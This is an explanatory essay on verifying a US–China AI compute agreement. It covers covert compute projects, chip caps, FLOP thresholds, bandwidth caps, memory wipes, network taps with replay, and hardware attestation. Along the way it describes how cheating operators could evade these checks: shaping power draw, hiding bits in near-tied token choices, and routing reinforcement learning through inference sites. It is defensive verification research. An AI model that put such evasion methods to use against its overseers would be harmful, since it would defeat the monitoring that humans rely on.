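The AI Futures Project's estimate is much longer than most of those in the table. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project thinks it would take "somewhere north of a decade" before the hidden 1.5% of compute could give China a decisive advantage. The danger at that point would be an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

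In the branch where the companies race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after Plan A's pause would begin. One reader of the announcement calculated that in the branch with a covert project, China reaches superintelligence in about 2044, even though companies have been publishing their research all along. The reader asked why one year's work would take more than ten. The AI Futures Project replied briefly that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have far less of it than a normal one.

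Compute drives progress partly because researchers test new methods by training models with them. A project with few chips runs fewer and smaller tests, so it learns more slowly. The best guess in the suggestions for further work on *Plan A* is that ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger reductions, a project with 30 times less compute would be about 14 times slower, with an interval of 6 to 22. Starting in 2030, it would need until about 2044 to do what the leading labs could do in one year.

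That matches the reader's date, so the branch may be based on a ratio near 30. With a ratio of 400, the same rule would stretch one year's work to more than a century. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whose compute one compares with the covert project's. It also depends on the current rate of software progress, which accounts for most of the team's uncertainty about the slowdown. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan.

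The main difference between the table and the paper's model is that the table assumes a covert project receives all its methods without having to discover any, while in the model it has to discover many of them itself. A rough way to connect the two is to suppose that a fraction *φ* of the world's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, reaches the project in a form it can use. The wait is then ln(*R*/*B*) / (*φ* ln(*g*)). At *g* = 6, a ten-year wait requires *φ* to be no more than about a third if *R*/*B* is 400, and no more than about a fifth if it is 30. The project's own discoveries would shorten the wait further.

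The authors expect so little leakage, even though their plan makes companies publish their research, because they think there should be less to leak. The two governments would hold back new algorithms and let legal models improve mostly through more chips. This lowers *g* in the formula for everyone.

Some methods also help only when used with a lot of compute. A commenter on the announcement, who mostly supports the plan, estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If the covert project could use only the other 10%, the wait at *g* = 6 would be 33 years for a ratio of 400 and 19 years for a ratio of 30.

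But the covert project in this scenario is large by ordinary standards. Running at 40% of their peak rate, its 500,000 H100e would perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The hidden cluster could do twelve such runs in its first year, so most methods that worked at the largest scales of 2025 would work there too. It couldn't benefit from methods that help only at much larger scales.

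The covert project would also struggle to get help from legal AI systems, which by the mid-2030s would be as good as top human experts. The modeller who commented on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks monitoring inference would make it very hard to use these systems for secret AI research. The modeller gives about a 10% chance that a covert project develops AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and around a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously degrades by then.

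The 10% figure depends on both the speed of the project and the chance that nobody finds it. It could be right even if a project that stayed hidden would need only five or six years, as long as most projects were caught sooner. The "decade" depends only on speed, so it requires either slow algorithmic progress or little leakage.

### A much more efficient algorithm

Assuming a steady *g* leaves out sudden jumps. A single discovery that cuts the compute requirement by a factor of *J* shortens the wait by ln(*J*)/ln(*g*) years, which is about two years for a tenfold cut at *g* = 3. If *J* is at least *R*/*B*, the discovery eliminates the wait.

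One critic who commented on the announcement expects a jump of that kind. If researchers remain free to communicate, the critic argues, they will probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Restricting large data centres would no longer help after that, so the critic would also restrict the spread of research.

The human brain is some evidence that such an algorithm is possible. A commenter on the suggestions for further work on *Plan A* puts the brain's computation at one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second, about the peak rate of one H100. By that estimate, 500,000 of these chips have the raw computing power of 500,000 human brains. Other estimates of the brain's computation are a hundred times higher or lower, and nobody knows how to write the algorithm. One of the plan's defenders replied with the opposite conclusion to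 the commenter's, that a safe agreement should hold back algorithms and let AI advance through more chips, as Plan A does, because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips do not.

Another reply is that large architectural improvements that work with much less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, though advances in neuroscience might make them easier. This is a fair reason to think a jump is unlikely in any one year, but an agreement has to last for many years. If the yearly chance is 2%, the chance of at least one jump in ten years is 18%, and if it is 5%, the chance is 40%.

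Plan A would probably lower the yearly chance of a jump in algorithms, since it would fund and permit less research into new methods, but it would make any jump more damaging. Another commenter noted that an easy breakthrough matters more in a world that has built up compute and suppressed algorithmic progress than in one that did the reverse.

The AI Futures Project's own scenario includes a near miss in which a company believes it is close to *continual learning*, the ability of an AI to keep learning on the job from relatively little data. Research transparency makes the news public almost at once, and a frantic debate follows. Safety checks at that point depend on studying a model before release, and a model that picks up new skills afterwards would undermine them. According to the scenario, the breakthrough would also be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Regulators could stop legal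 companies from using the method, but covert projects that had learned about it could still use it.

### Capping compute instead

If algorithms are so hard to contain, an agreement could limit chips and let algorithms advance. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson proposes starting this way. He would ban the building of new chips and chip factories, and raise capability slowly through better software.

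Davidson worries about what happens if Plan A breaks down. By his reading of its supplements, the world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He takes Plan A to estimate that each tenfold increase speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. A collapse in 2033 would then lead to an explosion 25 times faster than one in 2030. A collapse in 2040 would lead to one about 600 times faster, which could fit a year's progress into less than a day. (With the factor of six in the suggestions for further work, the last figure would be about 1,300.) He adds that whoever broke the deal could adopt every published method that the regulators had banned.

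The comparison is less favourable to him for covert projects. Under Plan A, a project with a fixed number of hidden chips falls further behind each year. If it starts with one chip for every 400 in the world and the total grows 10,000-fold, it ends with one in 4 million. Under a chip cap, it keeps its original share, and any software the legal companies develop may leak to it. An author of Plan A made a similar point about a complete shutdown of AI development. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little in Plan A's world of 2040, but it might matter a great deal in a world with few other chips, after ten or a hundred times more algorithmic progress.

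Davidson accepts that leaks are a serious drawback and suggests partial remedies. Companies could tighten their security, and regulators could favour methods that only work with very large amounts of compute. Engineers could design the legal hardware and software for each other, so that stolen software would run very inefficiently on a covert project's chips. The last two measures would lower *φ*, the fraction of progress that a covert project can use, even if the ideas leaked.

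His other concern about his own proposal is safety. Without enough chips to run very large models that reason in readable sentences, developers may have to rely on smaller models that reason in "neuralese" (strings of internal numbers that people can't read). He isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but prefers to start with the chip cap because it is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later, but will be very reluctant to destroy thousands of data centres once they have built them.

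Other people close to *Plan A* are sympathetic to a chip cap. A contributor from Lightcone, whose staff worked on the document for months, prefers a version in which heavy limits on chip supply slow algorithmic research without forbidding it, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. The suggestions for further work on *Plan A* also describe limiting capability through compute as more enforceable than the published plan.

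A commenter on the announcement illustrates why with a hypothetical case. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its chatbot smoother to use, and academics suspect that the method also makes it smarter. While a small American agency makes enquiries, rival companies copy the method. Months later there are signs that it makes models more inclined to scheme, but by then governments are occupied with other disputes. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation can slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If that is right, and *g* would otherwise be 6, the wait for a ratio of 400 rises from 3.3 years to at most 6.7, which is still less than a decade.

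A chip cap is easier to inspect, but a fixed cap would not keep capability constant as algorithms improve. To keep it constant, governments would have to cut the permitted number of chips by a factor of *g* every year, which at *g* = 3 means scrapping two-thirds of them annually. Plan A has to slow algorithmic progress directly, while a chip cap relies on scarce compute to slow it.

### Phones, laptops and small clusters

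Plan A deliberately exempts the largest pool of uncounted computing power, which is phones and computers. It estimates that training one frontier model with today's methods would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If the model's ability stays fixed and *g* is 3, that share falls to 0.2–0.4% after three years. If *g* is 6, it falls to 0.02–0.05%, which is a few million devices. Criminals have secretly controlled that many computers before, when the Conficker worm infected millions in 2008 and 2009.

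Those devices would still be bad at the job, and a model that matches the 2026 frontier may not be the one that governments fear in 2035. But Plan A's trigger for revisiting the exemption is a doubling of consumer hardware, regardless of any improvement in methods. If that doubling happened, according to Astral Codex Ten, governments might cap production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Laptop owners would not need a licence, but they might pay a tax on their laptops until the new chips arrived.

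Doubling algorithmic efficiency does as much to make a given model trainable on consumer hardware as doubling the hardware does. Algorithmic efficiency doubles in less than eight months at *g* = 3 and less than five at *g* = 6, while the hardware won't double until the mid-2030s. A better trigger would multiply the amount of hardware by algorithmic efficiency, so that regulators respond to what the world's consumer devices could train, regardless of how many there are.

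Small clusters of proper AI chips could become a problem too. Astral Codex Ten warns that an agreement that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines. Its stated hope is to finish the work before then, within "a few decades". If a university's cluster has 1,000 H100e and the starting requirement is 200 million, the requirement has to fall by a factor of 200,000. That would take 21 years at *g* = 1.8, 11 years at *g* = 3 and 7 years at *g* = 6. So this deadline, like the ten-year one, is realistic only if algorithms improve more slowly than most estimates suggest.

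Training also gets cheaper because the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $9 million in five years if *g* is 1.8, and about $700,000 if *g* is 3. A commenter on the announcement reached a similar range, $1 million to $10 million, from rough long-run rates of progress in hardware and software. Spending on that scale would not stand out in a company's accounts.

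### Legal thresholds in FLOP

Laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate have the same weakness. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents.

Suppose a model of 2024 sat exactly on that line. Two years later, a developer could match it with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at *g* = 3, or 2.8 × 10^23 at *g* = 6, and the presumption would not apply. In chips, 10^25 FLOP is about 290 days' work for 1,000 H100s at 40% of their peak rate. After two years, 111 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time at *g* = 3, and 28 could do so at *g* = 6. (The hidden cluster of 500,000 would pass 10^25 FLOP in 14 hours.)

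As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, developers well behind the frontier train with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a fixed threshold at that level covers a growing number of models that are unremarkable for their time. It also misses new models that are as capable as those it was written for, and it doesn't count the computation that a model uses after training, when it may reason at length before answering.

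The Act allows for some of this by using the threshold as a first filter that officials can correct. The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can designate a model below it if other evidence suggests that the model is dangerous. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not dangerous.

A treaty between rivals has no such officials unless both sides agree to appoint them. If both had to consent to every change, then at *g* = 6 each year of delay would make the threshold too high by another factor of six. The parties could instead write a schedule into the treaty that divides the threshold by *g* every year, but they would have to agree on a value for *g*. If they chose 3 and the true figure was 6, the threshold would be 32 times too high after five years. The reverse error would make it 32 times too low and forbid a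 good deal of harmless work.

One commenter on the announcement thinks that all of Plan A depends on whether frontier AI continues to need large amounts of compute, and that this should be the plan's main tripwire. Inspectors could fix a set of tests and record each year the least compute any legal developer needs to pass them. Both governments could then use the same figure for *g*, but it would be a lower bound, because a covert project with a better method would have no reason to report it.

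## Physical limits that keep a data centre to inference

Inspectors who have located every chip in a country still don't know whether the chips are training models or running them. Monitoring the power draw from second to second isn't conclusive, because an operator can control how it varies. In a 2026 demonstration, a chip trained a small neural network while its power draw traced the outline of a reclining man.

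Most rules on how a country may use its chips would require inspectors to learn something about what the chips are computing. Inspectors would have to add up the operations in each run to enforce a ceiling on training FLOP, and identify the model to enforce a list of approved models. A rule that a site may run finished models but never train them is easier to enforce, because training moves far more data between machines than inference does, and inspectors can measure or restrict that flow without reading the data. *Plan A* lets companies keep training, so it could not limit every site to inference, but an agreement could confine training to a few heavily inspected sites and limit the rest to inference.

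The rule would also make a pause in training much cheaper. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down. With working verification tools, operators could turn them back on. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends an inference-only retrofit as the first demonstration of verification equipment.

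A data centre limited to inference can still run any model for any purpose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for rival states, argues that the split between training and inference therefore reveals little about compliance with more specific rules, such as a ban on unapproved models or on AI-run fraud.

### Two networks

The chips in a large AI data centre sit in cabinets called racks, which hold 72 chips each in one of Nvidia's recent designs. Each rack connects to two networks. The *backend* network connects racks to one another and carries the large amounts of data that chips exchange when they work on the same job. The *frontend* network carries users' prompts and the model's responses, and occasionally a whole model when the operator loads one. Chips within a rack are connected by separate, faster links.

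Chips in H100 clusters generally connect to one another at 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. At that rate, 72 chips could exchange 3.6 TB per second with the rest of the building. The frontend network might carry 1 TB per second per rack, though this is a rough estimate.

Training needs the backend because developers usually train many copies of a model at once, each on different text. After every step, each copy has a *gradient*, a list of numbers indicating how to adjust each parameter. The copies have to combine their gradients before the next step, or they become different models. In inference, copies that answer different users don't need to exchange data.

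Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the network traffic of training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, its gradient takes up about 1.3 TB. If a training step lasts ten seconds, a machine that sends and receives one gradient per step averages about 260 GB per second. For inference, they assume that each chip handles at most about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. At two bytes per token, a 72-chip rack then needs only 1.4 MB per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training traffic.

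They also measured the difference on a cluster of two machines with two chips each. Training sustained about 1 GB per second between the machines, and inference averaged about 10 kB per second, again a ratio of about 100,000. The models were small and the chips were several years old, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for any particular limit for a modern data centre.

Some operators do use the backend during inference for one large item, the "KV cache", which they pass between racks. It holds the model's intermediate results for the text it has already read. Operators could probably rewrite their software to keep each cache inside one rack. Alternatively, inspectors could allow backend links within isolated groups of a few racks, but a larger group can also train a larger model.

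### Removing one network and capping the other

Plan A proposes physically removing the backend network. This would do little by itself to prevent training, because the frontend network is fast enough to replace it. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, has a gradient of 1 TB. A frontend link of 1 TB per second could send that gradient in one second, while the computation for a training step takes about ten seconds.

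So the frontend needs a cap as well. At 10 MB per second, the same gradient takes

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. Ordinary text traffic needs only a few MB per second per rack and fits under the cap. Conventional training would slow down about 10,000-fold, from ten seconds a step to more than a day. If inspectors might miss 0.1% of the chips anyway, there is little point in slowing training more than a thousandfold, since a cheat would do better to use the hidden ones.

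Training methods that communicate less weaken the bandwidth limit, and nobody has measured how much slowdown would remain at frontier scale.

A looser cap might be enough if the agreement added other restrictions. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by Lucid Computing, a company that designs verification systems, proposes dividing data centres into rack-sized "pods", each capped at 125 MB per second. A router would send every request to a random pod, which would make it hard for pods to exchange data with chosen partners. Each pod would have only enough memory to run the largest permitted model. Training needs roughly six to ten times as much memory per parameter as inference, so a pod would hold at most about a sixtieth of the memory needed to train a model ten times larger than the permitted one.

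Lucid Computing estimates that these restrictions would make training such a model at least 350 times less efficient. Nobody has built or attacked the system. The estimate comes from an AI-generated appendix and covers only models larger than the permitted size.

The time needed to send 1 TB depends heavily on the chosen rate:

| Link or limit | Rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Backend network | 3.6 TB/s | 0.3 seconds |
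| Frontend network without a cap | about 1 TB/s | 1 second |
| Lucid Computing's cap per pod | 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours |
| Cap in the example above | 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit between machines | 1 MB/s | 12 days |

No cap of this kind prevents a rack from training a model by itself, though for now this would be slow. A rack of 72 current chips performs about 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP per second in training, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take some 55 years. But if better methods cut the compute required by a factor of three each year, then after five years a rack could train an equally capable model in under three months. The permitted size of an isolated rack or island would therefore have to shrink as algorithms improve.

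### Enforcing the cap

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre at its "north-south uplink", the connection between its clusters and the outside world. A bandwidth cap at that point would not limit gradients, which can pass between racks without leaving the building, so each rack needs its own limiter.

The limiter also has to be outside the operator's control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used monitoring software that ran on the inspected machines, which they call trivial to spoof. They see it as a way to build confidence within one country, where a company might install it voluntarily in a few weeks. Between rivals, a separate device would have to restrict the traffic. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could install a device it had built, connected in series so that data would have to pass through both. Inspectors would still need to check the building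 for extra cables and hidden wireless equipment.

An agreement could go further and require buildings designed only for inference. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes such facilities, divided into isolated sections and fitted with "data diodes", which let data travel in only one direction. They are meant to stop foreign spies from stealing or altering models. RAND thinks builders could use proven technology, but the limited connectivity and fixed software would make the sites unsuitable for general use. A treaty would also have to cover existing data centres, and rebuilding them all would take far longer than adding limiters.

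### What the cap would hamper

Video is the hardest legitimate use to fit under the cap. A compressed high-definition stream needs about 5 megabits (0.6 MB) per second, so a cap of 10 MB per second leaves room for about 16 streams per rack. The same rack might handle a thousand text conversations at once. The cap would constrain AI agents that operate a computer by watching its screen, and robots that send camera images to a model in a data centre. Allowing a thousand streams would require raising the cap to about 625 MB per second, which would let a 1 TB gradient through in 27 minutes.

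Generating video may be less of a problem than taking it as input, because a model does so much computation for each second of video it generates. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, five-second clips at low resolution produced less traffic than still images. Image traffic peaked at about 700 kB per second, under the limit of 1 MB per second, but the test used at most four chips. At the same traffic per chip, a 72-chip rack generating only images would reach at least 13 MB per second.

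Lucid Computing calculates that a busy pod receives up to about 6 MB per second when users send text, and 30–60 MB per second when many of them send images. A cap of 10 MB per second would therefore suit a site that serves text, and other sites would have to negotiate exceptions. One compromise for video is a high cap on incoming data and a low one on outgoing data. The low outgoing cap would still hinder training, because racks that train together have to send gradients as well as receive them. But an operator could use the fast incoming link to load altered parameters.

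The bandwidth cap also makes loading a permitted model slow. At 10 MB per second, a 1 TB model would take 28 hours to arrive, so operators need a faster route that carries only permitted models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest putting the model on a server the verifier trusts, checking there that it is permitted, and then sending it to the racks.

Developers would also have to reorganise some of their work. Under Lucid Computing's design, a model would search the web or run a program by sending a request to a computer outside the pod, which would do the job and return the result as a new prompt. The restrictions would have little effect on companies that only serve text, but would be much more disruptive for researchers who debug models interactively or write their own low-level code.

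### Wiping the memory

A cap limits how fast a rack can send out training results, but the rack could still train a model for weeks and send the result slowly. Memory wipes would prevent this by removing any unapproved changes to the model. At regular intervals, the operator would erase everything stored in the rack, prove the erasure to the verifier, and reload only approved software and parameters.

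The wipe has to erase everything that stores information, including the chips' high-bandwidth memory, ordinary working memory and disks. It has to erase them all at once, because an operator who erased one disk at a time could keep the data by moving it between disks. A few megabytes will always remain, because they hold the program that performs the wipe.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with a method called *proof of secure erasure*. The verifier sends the rack a short random number, the seed. The rack uses it to calculate a long series of numbers, called labels, and fills its memory with them. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and checks the replies against its own calculations. If the operator has kept old data in some of those locations, the labels that belong there are missing.

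A cheat might try to recalculate a missing label when asked for it, so the verifier sets a time limit. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which its processor could perform about 40,900 of the basic calculations, called hashes. The firm arranged the labels so that reconstructing any one would take at least 65,536. The verifier could avoid the calculation by streaming random data into the rack, but filling 500 TB over a 400-gigabit link takes two to three hours.

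The number of random checks a verifier needs depends on the smallest amount of hidden data it must be able to detect. As with chips on a declared list, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of detecting hidden data that fills 1% of the storage. In a 500 TB rack, 1% is 5 TB, enough to hold several large models. To detect 50 GB with the same confidence, the verifier would need about 30,000 checks.

Amodo Design first erased most of the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Disks were the bottleneck. Filling a 1 TB drive took 95 minutes, at an average of about 160 MB per second rather than the advertised 4,000 MB. At that pace, a GB200 system (a newer Nvidia design) with 15 TB of disk would take about 24 hours. This figure is an extrapolation from one slow drive and assumes that the drives fill one after another, though people sometimes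 cite it as the measured time to wipe a rack.

The firm estimates that a GB200 tray, one of the shelves in a rack, would take 43 minutes if the system had no disks. All the trays would have to run at the same time for security, so a rack should take about as long as a tray.

Estimates of how much memory would escape the wipe differ enormously. One outside reading of the test's results puts the total at over 100 TB per rack, enough for a hundred copies of a 1 TB model. Amodo Design expects less than 1 GB once it has built a minimal operating system for the task. Disks contain spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach, but that an operator could use by altering the disk's internal software. The lower estimate probably leaves this storage out, so the two are not directly comparable.

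Moving the disks out of the racks would solve both problems. They could sit in a separate store that held only approved models, and the racks would reload quickly from it after each wipe. Amodo Design lists the layout of such a data centre as a question it still has to study.

Even 43-minute wipes take up a lot of working time if they are frequent. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for equipment that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the parties set the same targets for lost working time, a rack could work for about six and a half hours between wipes at 10%. In that time, a cap of 10 MB per second would let through about 230 GB, less than a quarter of the 1 TB gradient. At 1%, the rack would work for about three days and could send 2.6 TB, enough for two complete gradients. If each wipe took 24 hours, even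 the 10% target would mean nine days between wipes. Reducing the time lost to wipes therefore requires a tighter cap, which hampers more of the permitted work.

### Reinforcement learning

Bandwidth caps work best against *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning* to teach skills such as programming and mathematical reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update to the parameters makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Most of the computation usually goes into generating the attempts, which is inference.

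A developer could therefore do much of the training work at a site that obeys the cap. If generating attempts takes 90% of the computation, for example, racks restricted to inference could produce them as ordinary text, and the remaining 10%, the updates, could run elsewhere. An inspector could not tell from the volume of traffic whether the racks were solving a million mathematics problems for students or for a training run. This would especially help a covert project, since its few hidden chips would only need to handle the updates.

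The updated model has to return to the racks to make better attempts. A trillion parameters would take 28 hours to reach each rack through a 10 MB/s cap, and the next wipe would erase them. But developers can use a technique called LoRA to train a small set of additional parameters and leave the rest unchanged. If the additional set is a hundredth of the model's size, it arrives in 17 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would prevent reinforcement learning or LoRA. Lucid Computing's estimate of 350 excludes reinforcement learning inside a single pod.

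Some uses don't require the model on the racks to change, such as distilling its answers into a different model. Continual learning would further blur the line between training and inference, because a model that learned from each task would be training while it served customers.

A treaty could forbid developers from using a site's output for training, but compliance would depend on what happened to the text after it left the building. Inspectors could not learn this from bandwidth caps or memory wipes. They would need evidence of what work the racks were given and why, which they might get partly by recording the traffic and replaying samples of it.

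## Checking computations with taps, replay and proofs

An operator can falsify its logs, so a rival won't accept them alone as evidence of what the racks were doing. The verifier can instead make the operator commit to its records before anyone chooses which ones to check. A *network tap* copies the data passing through a cable without altering it. The verifier later picks a few computations at random and reruns them. If this *replay* yields the recorded output, the record is very probably true.

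### One request, from tap to verdict

Naci Cankaya of MIRI traces one request through such a system in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The request enters a monitored group of servers by cable, and the summary leaves by the same cable. A tap copies both, along with file transfers, staff logins and other customers' traffic. The tap has no software for telling them apart, which leaves hackers little to attack.

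The tap divides the stream into groups of packets and calculates a *hash* of each group. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone with the data can recalculate it, but nobody can practically recover the data from the hash or find different data with the same hash. The tap sends only the hashes, and both parties store them. It omits timestamps because a dishonest tap could hide a message in their last digits.

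The operator (the prover) stores the traffic and writes an index that links each request to its hashes. If the operator later changes one word of the summary, the data will no longer match the hash.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must bring the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre. Computers there reassemble the contract and the summary, run the declared model on the contract again, and compare the results. Other software checks whether the model is on an approved list and whether the agreement permits this use. If every check passes, only the list of checked hashes leaves the room.

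A prover that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the new summary differs from the old one, the prover may have lied about the model, but a technical fault could also cause the difference. If the computers in the room produce different results, none leaves the room and the parties have to investigate.

### Who has to trust which device

Neither government can fully trust a chip that the other supplied. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and such changes are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting nuclear warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

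Cankaya's design therefore has both sides trust only parts that contain no logic. The most important is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. An inspector can check it with a microscope. The design also needs links that carry light in only one direction, and walls that block radio signals.

The verifier trusts its own tap, but the prover does not, so a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover recalculates the hashes to check whether the tap added anything. A malicious tap might still send hidden information through tiny variations in the light or its timing. The prover removes these variations by converting the light into an electrical signal and back, then forwarding it with its own timing. The verifier gets a copy of the forwarded signal to check whether the prover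 altered it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same principle inside the tap, where processors that are not trusted by both parties check each other's hashes.

The sealed room contains at least three small computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The systems have to agree before a result can leave. Replaying a large model takes AI chips, which may be too complex for the verifier to trust. The verifier's own simple computer can still use them safely by giving them the contract but not the recorded summary, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

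The systems protect each other only if they don't share a flaw, so the parties should buy components from separate suppliers. An attacker can also practise on a replica of the whole arrangement before attacking the real one.

### How many false records escape

The verifier can't rerun everything without a second data centre. Suppose it checks a randomly chosen share *f* of the records. One false record escapes with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* false records all escape with probability

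(1 − *f*)^*n*.

At *f* = 0.1%, the chance that none of the false records is caught is 90% for 100 false records, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000. In the payoff example at the start, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection passed one third, which takes about 405 false records at this rate of checking.

The formula holds only if the prover commits before the draw and cannot predict it, and if replaying a false record always exposes it.

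As with chips on a declared list, how small a share of false records the checks can detect depends on the number of checks, not the total number of records. If 10,000 checks find no false records, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of all records are false. But Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, and 0.03% of those is about 5 million. Whether 5 million false records would matter depends on how much a cheater can do with each request.

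Suppose the replay computers have 1% of the data centre's computing capacity but need ten times as much computing per task, because they have to imitate chips of a different design. They can then check 0.1% of the work, so a cheat could expect to run about 1,000 false computations before one is sampled. If the agreement limits each computation to a million tokens on a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, 1,000 of them would use roughly 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about one eight-millionth of what was used to train Grok 4.

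### Work that leaves no record

Random sampling tests only what passed through the tap. A group of servers might do extra work and keep the result in its memory, or send it out by radio or along the power line. Bandwidth caps and memory wipes limit what a cheater gains this way, and verifiers can use other methods to look for the extra work itself.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could check compliance by itself if fully developed. Three are network taps, security features built into AI chips, and analog sensors (such as power meters) placed outside the chips. The other three rely on people and are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

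The main security feature is the *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement of which software it is running. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that sensitive data on such a chip is always either encrypted or in an area with restricted access. Baker and colleagues say that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any layer. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this kind of proof for inference as "near-term". Several cloud providers already run the technology, although the main commercial AI services don't yet offer it to their users. If it were required, companies could comply within two to three years.

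That timetable suits a national regulator better than a treaty. Researchers keep finding ways to break these environments, and China could reasonably worry that Nvidia would give an American operator the secret keys needed to forge a statement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate, openly designed processor beside each AI chip to issue "receipts" for its work. One unsolved problem is that an operator could smuggle in the results of other computations by disguising them as training data.

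Replay shows how much computing the declared work required, and analog sensors such as power meters can help estimate how much the chips did in total. A large difference suggests undeclared work. But the energy used per operation varies with the chip, its internal software and its cooling, so the verifier has to measure it on its own cluster. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates a worst-case bound on covert computing. The bound is 1.16 if the verifier knows only the power draw and the number format, and falls to 0.059 as the verifier adds checks and assumptions. Some of these assumptions are about what the cheat is trying to do, so the lower bound may not hold if the cheat has a different goal.

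A stricter idea is to keep the chips so busy with declared work that they have no capacity left for anything else. But chips typically use less than half of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. The operator would have to fill the rest with pointless calculations, which might slow its real work.

### Getting the same answer twice

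Two runs of the same model on the same input can give different answers even when nobody has cheated. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums among many circuits, and the order can depend on how many requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference in a total can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges.

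If the verifier accepts small differences in a replay, a cheat can send hidden information by choosing between words that the model rates almost equally. In one experiment on several models, replaying with whole-number arithmetic instead of the chip's own arithmetic allowed about 0.3 hidden bits per token, perhaps a tenth of what a token can carry.

The operator can avoid this by making its chips add in a fixed order. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that this reduces performance by about 5%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes its loss as minimal. Both reportedly use the method in production training. Alternatively, the operator could leave its software mostly unchanged and record the details that affect rounding. Only one of these, the number of requests processed together, changes from moment to moment. A computer of another design can then imitate the original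 additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, though he did not write the software for speed.

Large training runs are harder to reproduce. *OVIG* (2026) calls exact replay difficult to deploy in optimised training. It proposes comparing gradients from the two runs and accepting differences no larger than those between honest runs on different hardware. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the overhead of exact reproducibility at 1.6–8.2% for training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. But large models often have to split single layers among several chips, and existing reproducible settings for the traffic between those chips lose 64–89% of the bandwidth. A 5% overhead seems believable for systems that don't depend on such traffic, or whose engineers have rewritten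 the software that handles it.

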